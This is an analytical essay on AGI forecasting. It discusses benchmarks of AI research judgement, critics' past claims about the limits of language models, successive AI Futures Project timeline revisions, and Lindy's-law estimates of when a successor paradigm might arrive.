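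Some of the difficulty comes from the controls. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, the company Robocurve kept the same model, Astra, but let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. Astra then stood three bottles upright in all ten attempts, up from five in ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Better controls may not be enough for grasping, which also depends on touch and quick corrections. For AGI as defined here, the weakness matters mainly if it reflects a poor understanding of cause and effect, which is hard to distinguish from clumsiness in most of these tests.

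### Original ideas and research judgement

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell good research proposals from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt confident and saw a clear difference in quality. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

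Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on tests of agents.

With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would usually score between 40% and 60%. If a dozen models guessed independently, the best would typically score about 58%. Fable 5's result is therefore only weak evidence of good judgement, and the test is too small to rank the models reliably. But the low scores suggest that large gains in mathematics and coding haven't brought a comparable gain on this test.

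The human figure is also less impressive than it looks, because researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals, and the models could not discuss them at all. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that it would be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked the proposals over.

Models do much better when a research problem comes with a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming, so the test measured judgement more than coding skill. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that ratio, a result that takes the expert 40 hours on a chip would take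 the model about 17.

By this measure, the best models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores have kept improving at the old rate. Both trends could hold if the last few points are hard to gain, because a model that gets slightly better results may match the expert's score much earlier. The three-month figure is more relevant to a company short of chips, while the trend in final scores is more relevant to the quality of the finished research.

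TasteVal and TASTE measure different abilities. In TasteVal, the model works on a problem someone has already chosen and quickly finds out whether an idea worked, while in TASTE it has to judge an idea nobody has tried. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar gap in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Anthropic's own assessment, quoted in Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was that Claude Mythos 5.2 overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

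The mathematical results are now strong evidence that language models can be original in solving problems. The Navier–Stokes proof built on other people's technique, but disproving the Exponential Time Hypothesis required an algorithm that many experts had assumed couldn't exist. In both cases, though, people had posed the question decades earlier, and a proof checker could reject every bad idea. The evidence that models can be original in choosing problems is much weaker, which may be why the ARC Prize Foundation plans to make invention the subject of ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

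### The record of past claims about limits

Critics have often underestimated language models, but some of their claims have held up.

| Claim | What followed |
|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022: a model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table moves the objects on it | Failed by 2023 |
| Chollet, 2024: simply scaling up language models wouldn't solve ARC-AGI-1 | Held for pretraining, but a language model with reinforcement learning succeeded within months |
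| ARC Prize, before March 2026: AI would need many more actions than people to master a new game | Failed by September 2026 |
| Marcus, 2022: in 2029 AI still won't be able to turn any written proof into a form that a computer can check | Close to failing, since AI has done this for very difficult proofs |
| Marcus, 2022: in 2029 AI still won't be able to work as a competent cook in any kitchen | Holding so far |
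| Sutton, 2025: language models don't learn continually | Holding for the weights, though external notes help |

Six claims are too few to calculate a reliable failure rate, especially as people remember the embarrassing ones. The claims that failed all involved tasks where developers could give a model plenty of practice or where the necessary knowledge was already in text. The claims that still hold involve physical skill or long experience.

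Chollet's claim also shows why a critic can be right about a method's limits and still be wrong about timing. Larger pretraining runs didn't solve his puzzles, but companies changed how they trained language models instead of giving up on them. A forecast based on the limits of current training methods has to allow for changes to those methods.

When the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was still 7.8%, Alberto noted that if the trend continued, models would master the benchmark by the end of the year. They did so in September. But models have repeatedly done well on benchmarks without becoming dependable employees. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

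### When a language model becomes something else

None of the improvements behind the ARC results looks like a new paradigm in the sense used earlier, a change that would stop the old trends from applying. Keeping a model's reasoning between moves changes the software around the model. Extra practice on games or robot tasks and occasional updates on recent text are more of the same training.

A language model that kept learning from its work would be a different kind of system from today's models if most of its usefulness came from what it had learned since release. After a year, a copy working in a hospital and a copy working in a law firm might have very different abilities. Today's indices give each model one score, measured around the time of release, which would be a poor guide to what either copy could do. Even if the underlying network were still a transformer, forecasters would need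 to measure how quickly the copies learned and whether what one learned could be transferred to the other without damaging what the other already knew.

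## How these assumptions change the forecast dates

Current forecasts range from 2027 to the middle of the century. They use different milestones, so a date means little unless the reader knows which milestone it refers to and which route the forecaster expects.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Expected route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | AI automates AI research |
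| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | AI research first, then everything else |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Much faster progress | Probably within a year or two | AI research first |
| Amodei, February 2026 | "Country of geniuses in a data center" | Roughly even odds within one to three years | Scaling |
| Khoja, 2025 | 95 out of 100 on the ten-ability score | 50% by the end of 2028 | General models and ordinary engineering |
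| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | AI research first |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person | 2030 to 2045 | A new way of learning |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Broad automation pays for more chips and data |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Beating 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 (superforecasters) or 2050 (experts), if this century | None specified |

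Patel and Erdil both expect AI to keep improving, but their AGI forecasts are about ten years apart, mainly because Patel thinks automated researchers will speed up everything else and Erdil doubts it. Patel's forecast used to be closer to Erdil's, and he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 on the Limitless Podcast.

The institute's panel is harder to compare with the others because its test is stricter than most and the panel answered in April and May, before most of this year's evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Both differences must explain some of the gap between 2050 and 2027, but the medians don't show how much each contributes.

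### Four forecasts in a year

The AI Futures Project has published four sets of forecasts since December 2025, which makes them useful for seeing which evidence changes a forecast date. These are its members' median dates for the Automated Coder, the milestone at which coding is fully automated.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | None |
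| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | None |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The AI Futures Project attributed the April change mostly to METR's data on coding tasks. New models had kept up with the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his requirement for an Automated Coder from an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years to the same rate on tasks that take one year. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

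Time horizons turned out to be an unreliable basis for forecasting a date. A METR researcher, who published a simplified version of the group's model, objected that the original was too sensitive to one setting, which controls whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier. Changing that setting could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

By August the forecasters preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. In the simple version that Lifland and colleagues describe, Kokotajlo's central guesses were that engineers were already working twice as fast, that the uplift's excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Going from an excess of 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which Anthropic's staff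 surveys suggest once the forecasters correct for an unusually strong model, the date would be November 2027. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 would add less than four months.

The August forecasts differ much more in their 90% dates than in their medians. All three forecasters gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by some point in the first half of 2027, but their 90% dates were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. They nearly agree on how soon AI could automate coding, but disagree about how long it might take if they have missed something. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland had already moved the December median from late 2030 to mid-2032 by judgement, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data.

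### The jump in November

In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, all the forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027. The largest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November.

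They then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that researchers report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads or does alone | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speed-up that comes with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
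| Tom Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations in the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the methods share so much data. Several use Anthropic's records or staff surveys, and the last depends directly on METR's estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Benjamin Todd also extrapolated Anthropic's figures and found near-full automation of the company's research plausible by the end of 2027, but he used the third method, so his result isn't separate confirmation. OpenAI's figures show a much smaller acceleration, and a forecaster who gave the two companies equal weight would have had less reason to change their forecast.

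A result that was very unlikely under a model is also a reason to trust the model less. Lifland and colleagues looked for the faulty assumption but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. They may have been wrong about a number that affects only 2026, or about something that will matter even more in 2027.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Mother Jones quotes Cotra as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". But the magazine also reports that most people in AI safety still think the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. It describes AI safety as a small world, which is another reason not to count each new short timeline as independent evidence.

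All the project's recent dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how some slowdowns would change them. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. If that began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, it would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These delays are small compared with the gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's dates.

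### Older forecasts and surveys

People have been forecasting AGI from trends in computing power for decades. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives several examples:

- In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, based on how much computation the brain does. In 1999 he changed this to 2040.
- In about 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, each predicted the late 2020s.
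- In 2020 Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a network comparable to the brain and got a median of 2050.
- Davidson's later model allowed for AI speeding up research and gave 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Moravec's first date was wrong and the other dates haven't arrived yet, so the AI Futures Project is generous in thinking this method has a surprisingly good record. Davidson's date moved by about a decade when only the inputs changed.

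The project also extrapolated AI revenue. Leading AI companies had a combined revenue of about $20 billion a year in late 2025, and it was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters admit this is a bit silly, because every earlier technology boom levelled off.

Few surveys have asked whether current methods will be enough. The best known comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose panel on the future of AI research published its report in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That figure is a share of respondents and doesn't imply that they gave scaling a 24% chance. "Current approaches" was also ambiguous because reasoning models were only a few months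 old, and a respondent who took it to mean larger pretraining runs could fairly claim to have been right. The survey is now mostly of historical interest.

Individual estimates of the chance that current methods will suffice cover nearly the whole range. Amodei sees only about a 5% chance that skill at checkable tasks won't carry over far enough, so he must think current methods are very likely to suffice. Marcus would put the probability of that close to zero. In an online debate, one participant estimated about a 65% chance that language models will be the key paradigm behind full automation of AI research if AGI arrives before 2035. Another replied that 2030 or 2032 would be a better cut-off, because growth in compute has to slow and easily available text will run short by then.

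### How long a new paradigm might take

People who think language models can't become AGI often conclude that AGI is far away. In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that this doesn't follow, because the next paradigm might come soon.

Alexander asks how far back AI research would have to go to find a different route to AGI. He arranges the main steps towards today's models, from the first neural networks in the 1950s to reasoning models in 2024, as a family tree. AGI will probably share some ancestors with language models. LeCun, for example, would keep deep learning and drop language models, while Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. The expected delay depends on the size of the missing discovery.

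To estimate the delay, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. It is possible to derive exact probabilities from one assumption. Let *a* be the paradigm's age and *L* the total time it will last. If today is equally likely to fall anywhere in that lifetime, the fraction that has passed, *a*/*L*, is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. A successor arrives within *t* years if *L* is at most *a* + *t*, so the fraction must be at least *a*/(*a* + *t*). The chance of that is:

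1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of a successor is 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 9/18, or 50%, within nine. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in a little over five years and 50% in sixteen. Even someone who is sure that language models won't be enough should therefore take the late 2020s or early 2030s seriously.

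Lindy's law also has a very long tail, which Alexander discusses less. It gives a 25% chance that the transformer's successor is more than 27 years away, and a 10% chance that it is more than 81 years away. Alexander considers the law a useful upper bound on the delay, because there are far more AI researchers than there used to be and AI will increasingly help them. That is a reasonable argument about the middle of the distribution, but it doesn't rule out a long delay if the problem is very hard.

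### Where to start the clock

Alexander's list has several possible starting points, and they give very different answers.

| Last comparable advance | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 8 months | 2 years | 67% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 16 months | 4 years | 50% |
| Transformers, 2017 | 3 years | 9 years | 31% |
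| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 5 years | 16 years | 20% |
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 20 years | 59 years | 6% |

The first two rows are too optimistic for this purpose, because critics of language models have already seen both advances and still think something is missing. The choice between 2017 and 2010 is more serious, but it changes the four-year chance by only 11 percentage points.

Lindy's law is easier to defend over a few years than over decades. If big advances instead come at random at a constant average rate, the two in about sixteen years (2010 and 2017) imply an average of one every eight. The chance of another is then 31% within three years and 68% within nine, compared with 25% and 50% from Lindy's law. The short-term figures are similar, but the longer-term ones depend heavily on which rule is right.

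Two cases are very little to base a rate on, and Alexander picked them because they turned out to matter. His list also has a 43-year gap between multi-layer networks and modern deep learning. Computers were too slow for most of that time, which is less of a problem now, but the gap shows that researchers can make a lot of progress on a good idea without turning it into the next paradigm.

### One advance might not be enough

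The formula estimates when an advance as important as the transformer will arrive, but it can't show that this advance will be the one AGI needs. In 2016, someone could have correctly said that the neural networks of the time needed a successor. The transformer arrived a year later, and critics say AGI still needs another advance.

If AGI requires two separate advances, say one for lasting learning and one for world models, and each has a 31% chance of arriving within four years, the chance of both is just under 10%. It would be higher if the first made the second easier to find, and lower if nobody could start on the second until the first was finished. The possible need for more than one advance is probably the biggest weakness in Alexander's argument, because the critics he answers have named several missing abilities.

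A new paradigm would also take time to develop. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander replies that most of this time went on scaling up, which companies have now done, so they could quickly train a promising new system at full size. His argument is persuasive for a method that runs well on existing chips and learns from existing data, but less so for Sutton's agents, which would also need slow real-world experience. The algorithm Byrnes expects would need hardly any scaling.

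Alexander's last argument is that companies have little reason to risk money on a new paradigm while language models keep improving. If progress stalled, he expects they would spend a few months trying ideas researchers already had, then continue at about the same rate from where language models had stopped. So extending today's trends might give the right date even if language models never reach AGI.

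Reasoning models are an example of this, because they took over when returns from larger pretraining runs were disappointing. But they were still language models, and OpenAI already knew how to train them. The other candidates, such as JEPA and OaK, are much less developed. If scaling stopped next year, companies could spend far more on them, but "a few months" would be a very optimistic estimate.

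### Combining the possibilities

A forecaster doesn't have to decide whether language models will be enough. It is better to estimate the date in each case and weight the results. The chance of AGI by a given year is:

P = p × q + (1 − p) × s

- *p* is the probability that the current paradigm is enough for AGI.
- *q* is the chance that it produces AGI by that year, if it is enough.
- *s* is the chance that a successor does so, if it isn't.

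These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Let *p* be 0.6, and let *q* be 0.7 for the end of 2032, six years from now. If a successor needs two years of scaling up, it has to arrive within four years. The formula for a nine-year-old paradigm gives a probability of 4/13, or 0.31, that it will. The current paradigm contributes 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and a successor contributes 0.4 × 0.31 = 0.12, for a total of 54%.

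| Change to the illustrative case | Chance of AGI by the end of 2032 |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Current paradigm enough: 0.9 instead of 0.6 | 66% |
| Current paradigm enough: 0.3 | 43% |
| Current paradigm certainly not enough | 31% |
| AGI by 2032 if it is enough: 0.9 instead of 0.7 | 66% |
| AGI by 2032 if it is enough: 0.4 | 36% |
| Successor needs no time to scale up | 58% |
| Successor needs five years to scale up | 46% |
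| Successor must be as big an advance as deep learning | 50% |
| AGI needs two advances, if the current paradigm isn't enough | 46% |
| Current paradigm enough: 0.3, and otherwise two advances | 28% |

Halving the probability that language models suffice lowers the total by only about 12 points. If *q* rose slightly, to 0.75, by the end of 2034, the more sceptical forecaster would reach 50% at about that time, only roughly two years after the other forecaster.

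The date by which language models would reach AGI, if they can, has a larger effect on the forecast than the probability that they can. A change of 0.1 in *q* moves the total by 6 points, compared with 4 points for the same change in *p*. The effect of *p* depends on the difference between *q* and *s*. If *q* is only 0.4, halving *p* lowers the total by less than 3 points, because language models would then be only slightly faster than waiting for something new. With numbers like these, two people who disagree about whether language models are a dead end can have almost the same forecast.

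Even if language models are certain to fail, the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 is 31% if AGI requires one successor to them, and 9% if it requires two. The argument that several hard problems remain therefore supports a long timeline better than the argument that the current paradigm has a fatal flaw.

The calculation so far also ignores the possibility that language models fall short of AGI but become good enough at AI research to find the approach that replaces them. Suppose there is a 50% chance of this, and that it would raise *s* from 0.31 to 0.7. The average value of *s* becomes 0.5, and the total rises from 54% to 62%. For the forecaster with a *p* of 0.3, the total rises from 43% to 56%, so the gap between the two forecasts narrows from 11 points to 6. This is close to Kokotajlo's position that current systems could have serious limitations and AGI could still come soon. Someone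 who shares Erdil's doubts about automated research would leave *s* at 0.31.

Finally, *p* should fall as time passes without AGI. In the original example, it should drop from 0.6 to about 0.4 if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2032. If AGI does arrive by then, there is a 77% chance that the current paradigm produced it, because that paradigm had a head start. The 65% from the online debate also applies only if AGI comes fairly early, so it would be too high to use as *p*.
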